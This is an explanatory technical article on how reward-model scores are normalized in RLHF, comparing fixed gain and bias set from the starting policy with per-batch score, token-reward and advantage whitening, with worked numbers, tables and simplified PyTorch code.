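# Normalizing reward-model scores once or on every batch in RLHF

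## Why reward-model scores are rescaled before training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its writing. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which people pick the best of several responses, and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a single number as its score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher scores.

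A reward model gives each complete response a number called the raw score. The score's zero point is arbitrary and its spread varies between reward models, so training code commonly rescales it before the language model learns from it. One method uses samples from the starting policy, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. Developers compute a multiplier (the gain) and an offset (the bias) from those samples, then freeze both. OpenAI's researchers did this in 2019. The other method, score whitening, subtracts the current batch's mean raw score and divides by the batch's standard deviation, recomputing both for every batch.

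Normalizing once or on every batch matters because scores change during training. Suppose a reward model gives the starting policy's responses a mean raw score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.6, and later gives the improved policy's responses a mean of 6.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the normalization constants are frozen, the mean reward rises too. With score whitening, which recomputes the constants on every batch, the mean reward is zero both times.

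### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the work behind OpenAI's 2019 code, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores on synthetic tasks. The reward model is usually a language model whose word-predicting layer has been replaced by a layer with a single output.

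To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for the chance that one item beats another. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(response 1 wins) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training maximizes the probability of the choices people really made, which comes to minimizing, over all the comparisons,

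loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Adding a constant c to every score doesn't change the loss, because each exponential gains a factor e^c that cancels between numerator and denominator. A response at 3.6 beats one at 2.0 with probability 0.83, and so does a response at 103.6 against one at 102.0, so the two reward models fit the data equally well. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. The same cancellation occurs in Ziegler and colleagues' setup, where labelers picked the best of four responses.

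Researchers have to choose which reward-model score counts as zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. For InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they set the average score of the labelers' demonstrations to 0.

The unit of the scores is also a convention, but the loss already fixes it. Doubling both scores in the example, to 7.2 and 4.0, raises the predicted probability from 0.83 to 0.96, which is a worse fit if people choose the first response 83% of the time. A gap of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one by assuming, among other things, logistic noise with a scale parameter of exactly 1. That parameter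 sets the unit. If it were 2, the same data would call for scores twice as far apart.

In practice, the training loss only loosely constrains the spread of a reward model's scores. If the model orders all its training pairs correctly, stretching its scores always lowers the loss further, so the final spread depends on when training stops and how strongly the developers penalize large weights. It also depends on assumptions about labelers' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which means a 90% preference for one clip over another implies a score gap of 2.83 points, compared with 2.20 under the plain formula.

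The spread also depends on which language model wrote the responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's likely responses and nearly identical scores to another's. In the example, the spread fell from 1.6 to 0.8 in this way, without any change to the reward model.

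Researchers who compare reward models tend to treat scale as arbitrary. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divided each model's score margins by the standard deviation of its scores before averaging across models. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which trained agents to play video games, reset the reward model's output to mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 every 100,000 steps. The value 0.05 was chosen by trial because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. Razin and colleagues give a theoretical reason for some of that sensitivity. They proved a lower bound on the time that idealized gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a set amount. The bound grows as the variance of the scores shrinks, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

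### One step of PPO

Early RLHF systems used the reinforcement-learning algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The order of PPO's operations determines what rescaling the scores can affect. Lambert's *Lecture 4* shows this order in code.

Each step begins with a batch of prompts (Ziegler and colleagues used 512 for summarization and 1,024 for style tasks). The current policy generates a response to each prompt. The reward model takes the prompt and response together and returns one raw score, which the code attaches to the response's last token (a token is a word or part of one). Normalization happens at this point, whether it applies a frozen gain and bias or whitens the scores.

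Next comes the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting policy. It takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each token the code takes the log-probability under the current policy, subtracts the log-probability under the starting policy, multiplies the difference by the KL coefficient β, and deducts the result from that token's reward:

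- last token: reward = score − β × (log π(token) − log π_start(token))
- every other token: reward = −β × (log π(token) − log π_start(token))

The penalty keeps responses varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores.

The effect of a given penalty coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes OpenAI's 2019 code using a three-token response whose log-probabilities have moved by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, and gives a starting β of 0.15 for the style tasks. If that response has a raw score of 3.6, one standard deviation above the starting policy's mean, and the score is left unscaled, the three token rewards are +0.05, +0.01 and 3.50. If the reward model's scores were half as large, the same penalties would be twice as large relative to them.

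The policy does not learn from these rewards directly. A value function, another network of roughly the policy's size, reads the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than that prediction. PPO usually computes it by generalized advantage estimation, which starts from the one-step surprise

δ_t = reward_t + V(text after token t) − V(text before token t)

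and adds up the surprises from token t onwards, multiplying each by a further factor λ, typically 0.95, for every token of delay. With λ = 1 the sum is simply the total reward to come minus the prediction. If the value function predicts 2.0 throughout, the three tokens above have advantages of 1.56, 1.51 and 1.50.

If the value function predicts 0 for every response, responses with raw scores of about 3.5 have advantages of about 3.5, and a poor response with a raw score of 0.4 has positive advantages too. This can happen at the start of a run. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's 2019 code set the value function's output weights to zero, so its first predictions were all zero, which is right on average only if the scores also average zero. For the summarization models and InstructGPT, OpenAI instead initialized the value function from the reward model's weights.

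The code then whitens the advantages by subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Lambert recommends this to keep gradients at a similar size from batch to batch. The policy update then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. PPO typically makes two to six passes over the same batch, and a token stops contributing to the policy gradient once its probability has moved more than about 10 to 20% in the favoured direction. The value function trains on the same batch, and the cycle repeats.

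Advantage whitening already removes an overall shift and scale, but it cannot correct the balance between the reward-model score and the KL penalty, which are both part of the reward. Multiplying the scores alone by ten cuts the penalty's relative weight to a tenth, and whitening then divides everything by a common number, which leaves that ratio unchanged. The value function also has to fit the rewards at whatever level and scale they have.

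### What a baseline leaves unchanged

A baseline is a quantity that the algorithm subtracts from the reward and that does not depend on the response chosen. The value function is a learned one. Subtracting a baseline is harmless on average, and the proof is short. Treat a whole response y to a prompt x as one action. The gradient of the expected reward R is

E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)],

where the average runs over responses drawn from the policy π. Replace R by R − b(x), and the extra term is

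E[b(x) ∇log π(y|x)] = b(x) Σ_y π(y|x) × ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = b(x) ∇Σ_y π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

The policy's probabilities over all possible responses to a prompt add up to one for any parameter values, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Adding 100 to every raw score therefore does not change the expected update, just as it did not change the Bradley-Terry loss.

The identity applies to an average over infinitely many responses, but a batch has only a few hundred. Each sampled response contributes its reward times a gradient, and if the size of that gradient is unrelated to the score, the mean squared contribution is proportional to the squared mean reward plus the reward variance. For the starting policy in the example, this is 2.0² + 1.6² = 6.56 without a baseline and 2.56 with the mean subtracted. For the improved policy, it is 46.88 without a baseline and 0.64 with the mean subtracted,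 or about seventy times the noise for the same expected update. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives this variance in the updates as the reason for standardizing scores on each batch. Shifting the scores can also affect how PPO limits changes in a token's probability, because the side on which the limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage, and a shift can change that sign.

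A value function that lags behind the rewards causes a subtler problem. Suppose all its predictions are 1 too low. In every δ except the last, the error is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The final token has no later prediction to offset the error, so its advantage is 1 too high, and the advantage n tokens earlier is 0.95ⁿ too high. In a 24-token response, the length in the 2019 style tasks, the first token's advantage is 0.31 too high. Where responses vary in length, a token's distance from the end depends on what the policy writes next, and the identity no longer applies. Many implementations also limit how far the value function can move on one batch. Lambert gives 0.2 as an example, in the same units as the reward. At that rate, going from a prediction of 0 to one of 2.0 takes roughly ten batches at best.

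The identity does not cover subtracting a quantity that depends on the response. The batch mean is such a quantity because it includes each response's own score, but the effect is small. In a batch of N independent responses, subtracting the mean multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N, a reduction of about 0.2% for 512 responses. Using the mean of the other responses avoids this reduction. The proof also does not cover dividing by a standard deviation, since it applies only to subtraction.

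A constant added at every token is more serious, because its total grows with length. *Parenting* (2019), a paper on training agents safely from human input, gives an example in which an agent can take a safe path or an unsafe one. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step gives the safe path a total of −6 and the unsafe one −5, so the agent takes the unsafe path. Yet the shifted rewards fit people's comparisons of equal-length clips exactly as well as the originals did. Language-model RLHF avoids this problem as long as the score is given once, at the last token, but operations on per-token rewards reintroduce it.

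### Four questions that tell the schemes apart

"Reward normalization" can mean any of several operations. They differ in which numbers the code rescales, which samples it uses to compute the mean and standard deviation, how often it recomputes them, and whether it rescales before or after combining the score with the KL penalty.

| Operation | Numbers rescaled | Source of the statistics | How often | Relative to the KL penalty |
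|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain and bias (Ziegler and colleagues) | Raw scores | Starting policy's samples | Once per trained reward model | Before |
| Bias only (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) | Raw scores, zero point only | Human-written summaries | Once | Before |
| Score whitening (*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*) | Raw scores | Current batch | Every batch | Before |
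| Token-reward whitening (Hugging Face, on OpenAI's 2019 code) | Per-token rewards | Current minibatch | Every minibatch | After |
| Advantage whitening (Lambert) | Advantages | Current batch | Every batch | After |

One run can combine methods from several rows. OpenAI's 2019 code used a fixed gain and bias, token-reward whitening and advantage whitening, so a developer who replaces the gain and bias with score whitening still has two more rescalings downstream.

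## Setting a fixed gain and bias from the starting policy

OpenAI's 2019 code stores two constants with the reward model, a gain g and a bias b, and returns

normalized score = g × raw score + b.

Ziegler and colleagues chose the gain and bias so that the starting policy's responses to the task's prompts had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. They said this was to keep the reward model's scale consistent across training.

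### Computing the constants

Hugging Face's 2023 walk-through of the code gives the steps:

1. Set g = 1 and b = 0, so that the reward model returns raw scores.
2. Draw prompts from the dataset that reinforcement learning will use.
3. Generate a response to each prompt with the starting policy.
4. Score the responses, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores.
5. Set g = 1/σ and b = −gμ, and freeze both.

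Multiplying every score by a gain g and adding a bias b changes the mean from μ to gμ + b and the standard deviation from σ to gσ. To reach a target mean m and standard deviation s, the code therefore sets g = s/σ and b = m − gμ. OpenAI's targets were m = 0 and s = 1. Hugging Face derives these formulas using normal distributions, but they hold for scores of any distribution.

In simplified Python:

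```python
@torch.no_grad()
def set_gain_and_bias(reward_model, start_policy, prompts):
    reward_model.gain, reward_model.bias = 1.0, 0.0
    responses = start_policy.generate(prompts)
    scores = reward_model(prompts, responses)  # one raw score each
    mu, sigma = scores.mean(), scores.std()
    reward_model.gain = 1.0 / sigma
    reward_model.bias = -mu / sigma
```

In the running example the starting policy's raw scores have mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.6, so g = 1/1.6 = 0.625 and b = −0.625 × 2.0 = −1.25. A raw score of 3.6 becomes +1, 2.0 becomes 0 and 0.4 becomes −1. A difference of one normalized point is 1.6 raw points, which means odds of about 5 to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring response, compared with 2.7 to 1 for a difference of one raw point.

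The reset in the first step is easy to leave out, but without it, running the function a second time undoes the normalization. With g = 0.625 and b = −1.25 already in place, the code would measure a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, set g = 1 and b = 0, and return raw scores again.

The samples should also come from the same generation settings as the training run, because a lower sampling temperature (which makes a model favour its most likely tokens) can change the mean and spread of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by building the temperature, 0.7 for the style tasks, into the starting policy.

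Normalizing also gives any reward that developers set by hand a stable meaning. In the 2019 style tasks, a continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens received a fixed reward of −1 in place of its score. After normalization, −1 is one standard deviation below the starting policy's average. If the scores are roughly normal, about 16% of the starting policy's acceptable continuations score lower than that. On the example's raw scale, −1 would be a much harsher penalty, 1.9 standard deviations below average, and only about 3% would score lower.

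*ppo norm* (2023), a short derivation, shows that a developer can get the same effect as a fixed gain and bias by changing the KL coefficient and letting the value function learn the shift. The constants are still convenient, because a developer can reuse settings from one reward model to the next.

### How many samples the constants need

The code estimates μ and σ from a finite sample, and any error stays in the constants for as long as they are in use. For N independent samples, the standard error of the mean is σ/√N. For roughly normal scores, the standard error of the standard deviation is about σ/√(2N). In the running example:

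| Samples | Error in μ (raw points) | Error in σ (raw points) | Error in the zero point (normalized points) | Error in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 256 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 4.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.03 | 2.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 1.1% |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. About a thousand seems enough for most purposes, because a 2% error in the gain has the same effect as a 2% error in the KL coefficient, which few developers tune that finely. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses per run, so sampling another 1,024 would add only 0.05%.

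These figures assume a different prompt for every response. Some prompts tend to get higher scores than others regardless of the response, so several responses to one prompt give less information about the overall mean than the same number of responses to different prompts. Suppose half of the example's variance of 2.56 comes from differences between prompts. Then 1,024 responses to 1,024 prompts give a standard error of 0.05, while four responses to each of 256 prompts give √(1.28/256 + 1.28/1,024) = 0.08. For a fixed number of responses, it is therefore better to use more prompts.

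Scores with long tails make σ harder to estimate because a few extreme responses contribute much of the variance. Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work shows some sign of this. Its smallest reward models, with a billion parameters, had a mean validation score of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.66. Their lowest scores were about 4.6 standard deviations below the mean and their highest 3.7 above it. Checking the lowest-scoring samples before freezing the constants would show whether a few broken responses had inflated σ.

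### Normalizing again after the reward model changes

The 2019 code ran this procedure both before and after training the reward model. The second pass is necessary because training on the comparisons changes the spread of the scores. It can also shift their mean by any amount, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Hugging Face explains the first pass, but a likely reason is that it starts reward-model training at a sensible scale. The reward model's output layer starts with random weights, so its first scores have an arbitrary spread. If that spread were 5, the untrained model would predict the winner of half of all pairs with more than 99% confidence, and would be wrong about as often as right. With a spread of 1, its confidence in the median pair is only 72%. The model had few updates in which to correct a bad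 initial scale. The style tasks had about 5,000 comparisons, and the code went through them once in batches of 8, which makes about 625 updates, while the learning rate fell to zero.

Normalization mattered more when Ziegler and colleagues collected data online, with people labelling fresh samples from the current policy during reinforcement learning. Each run used 20 reward models in turn, one trained at the start and 19 from later retrainings. Each retraining started from the original language model with a new random output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. At 512 responses a batch, the 2 million responses of a summarization run make about 3,900 batches, or an average of about 200 per reward model. The early models were replaced sooner because half of the additional labels were scheduled for the first 29% of the run.

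Hugging Face's reproduction gives some idea of how much the scales of successive reward models can differ, because it trained each size of reward model from four random seeds. The mean score varied much more between seeds than the spread of the scores did. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the mean had a standard deviation of 0.94 between seeds, while the spread varied by only 0.09 around 1.66. The mean varied by 2.4 and the spread by 0.2 for the 2.8-billion-parameter models, and by 1.5 and 0.08 for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models all learned from the same comparisons, whereas each of Ziegler and colleagues' retrainings also added new ones, so their scales may have moved further.

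Suppose that in the running example a retrained reward model raises the starting policy's mean score by 0.94, to 2.94, and its standard deviation by 0.09, to 1.69. With the old constants, the starting policy's average normalized score jumps from 0 to 0.59, although its responses haven't changed. The value function's predictions are then too low by a similar amount. If the code lets them move by at most 0.2 per batch, they need about three batches to adjust. Across 19 retrainings, such jumps would go in both directions. Running the procedure again gives g = 0.59 and b = −1.74, which returns the starting policy's normalized scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

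All 20 normalizations used samples from the starting policy, not the policy in training. This makes the reward models comparable, since each gives the same text an average score of zero. The current policy's average score can still jump when the reward model is retrained, but only if the new model rates that policy differently relative to the starting policy, which is the kind of change the new labels are meant to produce.

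If the code had used the current policy's samples, their scores at a retraining late in the example run would have had a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, giving g = 1.25 and b = −8.5. The gain would have doubled, and the average reward would have returned to zero, as it does under score whitening, though less often.

### Which responses to anchor on

The same formulas work for any set of responses, but the choice of set determines what a reward of zero means and where the starting policy falls on the reward scale.

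When the gain and bias are set from the starting policy, a reward of zero means "as good as before training". This is also the only choice that guarantees a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first batches. The 2019 code needed the zero mean because its value function initially predicted zero everywhere. The drawback is that the constants are specific to one starting policy. They no longer fit after more supervised training, and a reward of 0.5 in one run is not comparable with 0.5 in a run that started from a different policy.

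OpenAI's later projects shifted reward scores so that human-written text averaged zero, using the reference summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and the labelers' demonstrations for InstructGPT. Neither team describes rescaling the spread of the scores. Hugging Face's reproduction of the summarization project scored every reference summary in the supervised training set and used the mean to set the bias of the reward model's output layer. With 116,722 summaries, sampling error is negligible, and the method requires no text generation.

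A reward of zero then means "as good as the average human summary", and a one-point difference keeps its original meaning in odds. The starting policy's mean reward may differ from zero. In the summarization study, people preferred a large supervised model's summaries to the references 43% of the time. If every comparison had the same score gap, that gap would be log(0.43/0.57) = −0.28. In the running example, a starting policy of that quality would have a mean reward of about −0.28 and a standard deviation of 1.6. A shift of this size does little harm when the value function starts from the reward model's weights, as it did in that project, because it inherits the same zero point.

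InstructGPT's demonstrations are a less certain anchor than reference summaries. The summarization reward model was trained on comparisons that included reference summaries, whereas InstructGPT's was trained on comparisons between model outputs, so human-written answers were less like its training data. Labelers had also written some of the prompts behind the demonstrations, while the reinforcement-learning prompts all came from users of OpenAI's commercial service. If one kind of prompt draws higher scores, setting the average score to zero on the demonstrations won't make it zero on the reinforcement-learning prompts.

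The mean and standard deviation can also come from a separate calibration set, often the preference data itself. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), most open-source PPO code for whole-response rewards does this. It takes little compute because the responses already exist. But preference data mixes responses from many sources. The training half of OpenAI's summarization comparisons, for example, contains 47 different pairings of sources. The mean score across such a mixture need not match the mean for any single source, and quality differences between sources increase the standard deviation.

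If a calibration set had mean 1.0 and standard deviation 2.0 in the running example, the constants would be g = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The starting policy's normalized scores would then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Training can still work, but the KL penalty weighs more against the score than the developer may have intended. The developer could detect the mismatch before training by scoring a few hundred samples from the starting policy.

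For a single run, the starting policy is the safest anchor. Human references are more useful for comparing policies with different starting points. Comparing several reward models also requires a common unit, so Razin and colleagues put all of theirs on one scale.

### Rewards for parts of a response

A single pair of constants is enough when the reward model gives one score per response. Yin and colleagues trained a reward model that scores short segments of text instead, and found that a single mean and standard deviation no longer worked.

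Their method starts a new segment wherever the language model's next-token prediction is uncertain, with entropy above 1.75. The reward model scores each segment, and training fits the average of a response's segment scores to people's choices between whole responses. PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, so any error in the zero point is added once per segment. An error of −0.5 adds up to −10 over 20 segments.

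A segment's score depends on its position in the response. Responses tend to open with greetings and similar phrases, which have little to do with the question and receive low scores. When Yin and colleagues normalized with the mean and standard deviation of all segments in a calibration set, these openings received strongly negative scores. They argue that this teaches the policy to leave out ordinary courtesies, and call the result an "impolite LM".

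Their remedy makes the constants depend on position. Let p be a segment's place in the response, as a fraction that reaches 1 at the end. From 60,000 samples of preference data they computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each p, and fitted two lines:

Mean(p) = w_μ log p + b_μ and Std(p) = w_σ log p + b_σ.

Each segment's score then becomes (score − Mean(p)) / Std(p), and the code divides the result evenly among the segment's tokens. At p = 1 the logarithm is zero, so Mean(p) and Std(p) equal b_μ and b_σ, which correspond to the usual whole-response constants. The four fitted numbers stay fixed throughout the run, as a gain and bias do.

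To test the remedy, Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, with four versions of the normalization. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which another language model judges the responses. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Source of the constants | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
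|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 19.64% | 24.10% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
| All segments | 17.34% | 22.11% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
| Last segment of each response | 20.30% | 24.72% | 2,551 | 29.2% |
| Position-dependent fit | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |

The third row, which imitates whole-response constants, did no better than leaving the scores alone. Phi-3-mini had a length-controlled win rate of 18.89% before this training, and ordinary PPO with one score per response raised it to 27.05%. Unsuitable constants therefore lost more than segment rewards had gained. Yin and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread between runs, so the differences of a few points among the first three rows may be noise. The gap of more than ten points to the last row is less likely to be due to chance, although it shrinks to between three and five points on Arena-Hard.

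The explanation about greetings is probably incomplete. If scores rise towards the end of a response, constants taken from last segments would give most other segments negative scores, and the policy should learn to write less. But the run that used these constants produced the longest responses of the four.

Responses shrank more clearly in another of their comparisons, which used an ordinary whole-response reward model to score segments. Average length fell to 691 characters and the length-controlled win rate to 14.39%. Hugging Face's reproduction suggests a reason, since its researchers found that a whole-response reward model's outputs before the final token were almost always negative. In one summary, those outputs ran from about −7 to 0.24, and the final value was 0.65. Training had made only the final value meaningful as a score, so a gain and bias computed from final scores could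 not have made the earlier values usable.

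## Whitening rewards on every batch

Score whitening turns each raw score into (raw score − m) / s, where m and s are the current batch's mean and standard deviation. It needs no separate sampling run, because the training step produces the scores anyway. In the first batches of the running example, m is about 2.0 and s about 1.6, so a raw score of 3.6 becomes +1, as it does with the fixed constants. Late in the run, m is 6.8 and s is 0.8, so the same 3.6 would become −4, and a response needs a raw score of 7.6 to earn +1.

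### Two procedures with one name

"Reward whitening" often means something else, namely a step in OpenAI's 2019 code that rescales the reward of every token after the KL penalty has gone in. Both procedures can use the same function. In simplified Python:

```python
def whiten(x, shift_mean=True):
    mean = x.mean()
    std = torch.sqrt(x.var(unbiased=False) + 1e-8)
    z = (x - mean) / std
    return z if shift_mean else z + mean

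# Score whitening: one number per response, before the KL penalty
scores = whiten(raw_scores)

# Token-reward whitening: every token, after the KL penalty
rewards = -beta * (logp - logp_start)
rewards[:, -1] += scores
rewards = whiten(rewards, shift_mean=False)
```

With `shift_mean=True`, the whitening function's output has mean zero, and with `shift_mean=False`, the function adds the original mean back. Hugging Face's 2023 walk-through and its later summarization paper both describe the flag the wrong way round, although both print the correct code. verl, ByteDance's reinforcement-learning library, documents it correctly. The 2019 code whitens token rewards with `shift_mean=False`, so they keep their mean, but a developer who followed either incorrect description would centre them at zero.

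If m and s now stand for the mean and standard deviation of all the token rewards, the 2019 operation is

(reward − m) / s + m = reward / s + m(1 − 1/s).

Reward whitening divides every token's reward by s and adds the same constant to each, and this constant can push the policy toward longer or shorter responses. The division scales the score and the KL penalty equally, whereas whitening only the score changes the balance between them.

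The two procedures also respond differently to an improving policy. Responses in the 2019 style tasks are 24 tokens long. Without the KL penalties, which are small, 23 of a response's token rewards are zero and the last is its normalized score. For the starting policy, the token rewards have a standard deviation of √(1/24) = 0.20, so whitening multiplies them by 4.9. For the improved policy, the normalized scores have mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.5, so the token rewards have a standard deviation of 0.61 and whitening multiplies them by only 1.6.

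| Last token's reward | Starting policy, average response | Starting policy, one standard deviation better | Improved policy, average response | Improved policy, one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain and bias | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Score whitening | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fixed gain and bias, then token-reward whitening | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

Score whitening keeps the gap between an average response and a better one at 1.0. With token-reward whitening, the gap falls from 4.9 to 0.8. Most token rewards are near zero, so their standard deviation depends on how high the scores are as well as on how much they differ. Advantage whitening later removes much of this difference in size.

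### Why the code keeps the mean

Dividing rewards without centring them is older than RLHF for language models. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, listed nine additions that the standard PPO code makes to the published algorithm. One is reward scaling. The code keeps a rolling sum of rewards,

R_t = γR_{t−1} + reward_t,

where γ is the discount factor, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the values R has taken so far. It neither subtracts a mean nor adds one back.

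Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the additions by training simulated walking robots with every combination of them, using five random seeds per combination and choosing the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling was one of three additions that clearly affected the results and that the best runs needed. The experiment compared scaling with no scaling, so it does not show whether subtracting a mean would have done harm.

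The usual reason for not subtracting the mean reward comes from John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper. *DeepRLHacks*, an attendee's notes on a talk he gave in August 2017, records his advice to scale rewards but not shift them, because a shift affects the agent's "will to live". Suppose a robot earns 0.5 points for every step it stays upright, and its episode ends when it falls. If the code subtracts an average of 1.0 from every reward, each further step earns the robot −0.5 points, so it scores higher by falling at once.

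For a language model, ending the response is the equivalent of falling, so the advice bears on token-reward whitening but not on score whitening.

OpenAI's version only partly follows the advice. Dividing by the standard deviation alone would leave a reward of zero unchanged, but OpenAI's version subtracts the mean before dividing and adds it back afterwards. In the improved policy's batch above, this turns a zero into −0.08, while full centring would turn it into −0.21.

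Copying the older method exactly is not straightforward either. Engstrom and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so old rewards gradually drop out of the rolling sum. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 1, as is common in RLHF code, so the sum would keep accumulating across responses unless the code reset it for each one.

### The layers of the 2019 code

From raw score to policy update, the 2019 code handled rewards in this order:

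1. Apply the fixed gain and bias to the raw score.
2. In the style tasks, replace the score with −1 if the continuation has no full stop in the required place.
3. Deduct the KL penalty from each token's reward, and add the score to the last token's.
4. Whiten the token rewards of the minibatch, keeping their mean.
5. Compute the advantages and whiten them, this time centring them on zero.

An implementation can therefore use freezing and whitening together or choose between them. The frozen constants still matter when it uses both, because steps 4 and 5 come too late to change the size of the score relative to the KL penalty or the fixed −1.

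A developer who replaces the gain and bias with score whitening has to decide whether to write in the −1 penalty before or after whitening. If the code whitens first, the penalty is always one standard deviation below the current batch's average. If it writes −1 among the raw scores first, the penalty distorts the mean and standard deviation used for whitening. For example, if 5% of the improved policy's responses lack the full stop, replacing their scores with −1 lowers the batch mean from 6.8 to 6.4 and raises the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.9, which shrinks the differences between the other responses' whitened scores by more than half.

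Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends a variant that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of a response with no end-of-text token. This distorts the statistics less, but the penalty's size after score whitening still changes during the run. One raw point is 0.6 standard deviations for the starting policy and 1.25 for the improved one.

### Choices in the implementation

Ziegler and colleagues used one minibatch per batch, so whitening each minibatch was the same as whitening the whole batch. They made four passes over each batch, but Hugging Face notes that the code needs to whiten only once in this setup because the values don't change between passes.

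With several minibatches, whitening each minibatch gives different results from whitening the full batch, because the code reshuffles the batch before each pass. Hugging Face illustrates the shuffling with eight responses, numbered 0 to 7, in two minibatches of four. Response 0 shares a minibatch with responses 4, 6 and 7 on the first pass, and with 1, 4 and 5 on the second. Whitening within minibatches would give response 0 a different reward on each pass, even though its text and raw score stay the same. Whitening the full batch before splitting it keeps the reward the same across passes.

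Training on several processors raises a similar issue. The 2019 code split each batch across eight GPUs, and the whitening function that Hugging Face transcribes has no step in which the GPUs exchange statistics. Each GPU would then have whitened its own share, which is 128 responses in the style tasks and 64 in summarization. Computing the statistics over the full batch takes little extra communication. Each GPU sends the sum of its values, the sum of their squares and their count, and from the three totals every GPU can work out

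mean = sum / count and variance = (sum of squares / count) − mean².

The variance formula loses precision when the mean is large compared with the spread. With scores around 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its two terms, the mean of the squares and the square of the mean, are about a million and differ by 0.01. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.06 apart, so the computed variance can be zero or even negative. Such scores are possible because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Applying a fixed bias first, to bring the mean close to zero, solves the problem.

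Token-reward whitening also has to handle padding, the filler tokens that bring all the responses in a batch to the same length. The 2019 code always sampled a fixed number of tokens, and its whitening function does not handle padding. If 24-token responses were padded to 48 tokens and the padding counted as rewards of zero, the starting policy's token rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.20, and the whitened rewards would be 41% too large. verl's function takes a mask that marks the real tokens and computes the mean and variance from those alone. It still returns a value for every position, and the values at padding positions are generally not zero, so the surrounding code has to discard them. In the improved policy's batch, each would be −0.08, which adds up to almost −2 over 24 padding positions. Score whitening avoids this problem because each response has one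 score.

Two formulas for the variance are in common use. The population formula divides the sum of squared deviations by N, and the sample formula divides it by N − 1. TensorFlow, the software behind the 2019 code, uses the population formula in its moments function, while PyTorch uses the sample formula by default. Hugging Face shows the effect on a 3×3 grid of rewards that runs from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1:

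| | Variance | Smallest value after whitening | Largest value after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population formula | 0.0667 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| Sample formula | 0.0750 | 0.14 | 3.06 |

The whitened values average 1.6 in both cases, the same as the original grid, which confirms that `shift_mean=False` keeps the mean. The formulas produce standard deviations that differ by a factor of √(N/(N − 1)), a difference of 6% for nine values and 0.1% for 512. The choice of formula therefore hardly matters except in very small batches or when reproducing another codebase's numbers exactly.

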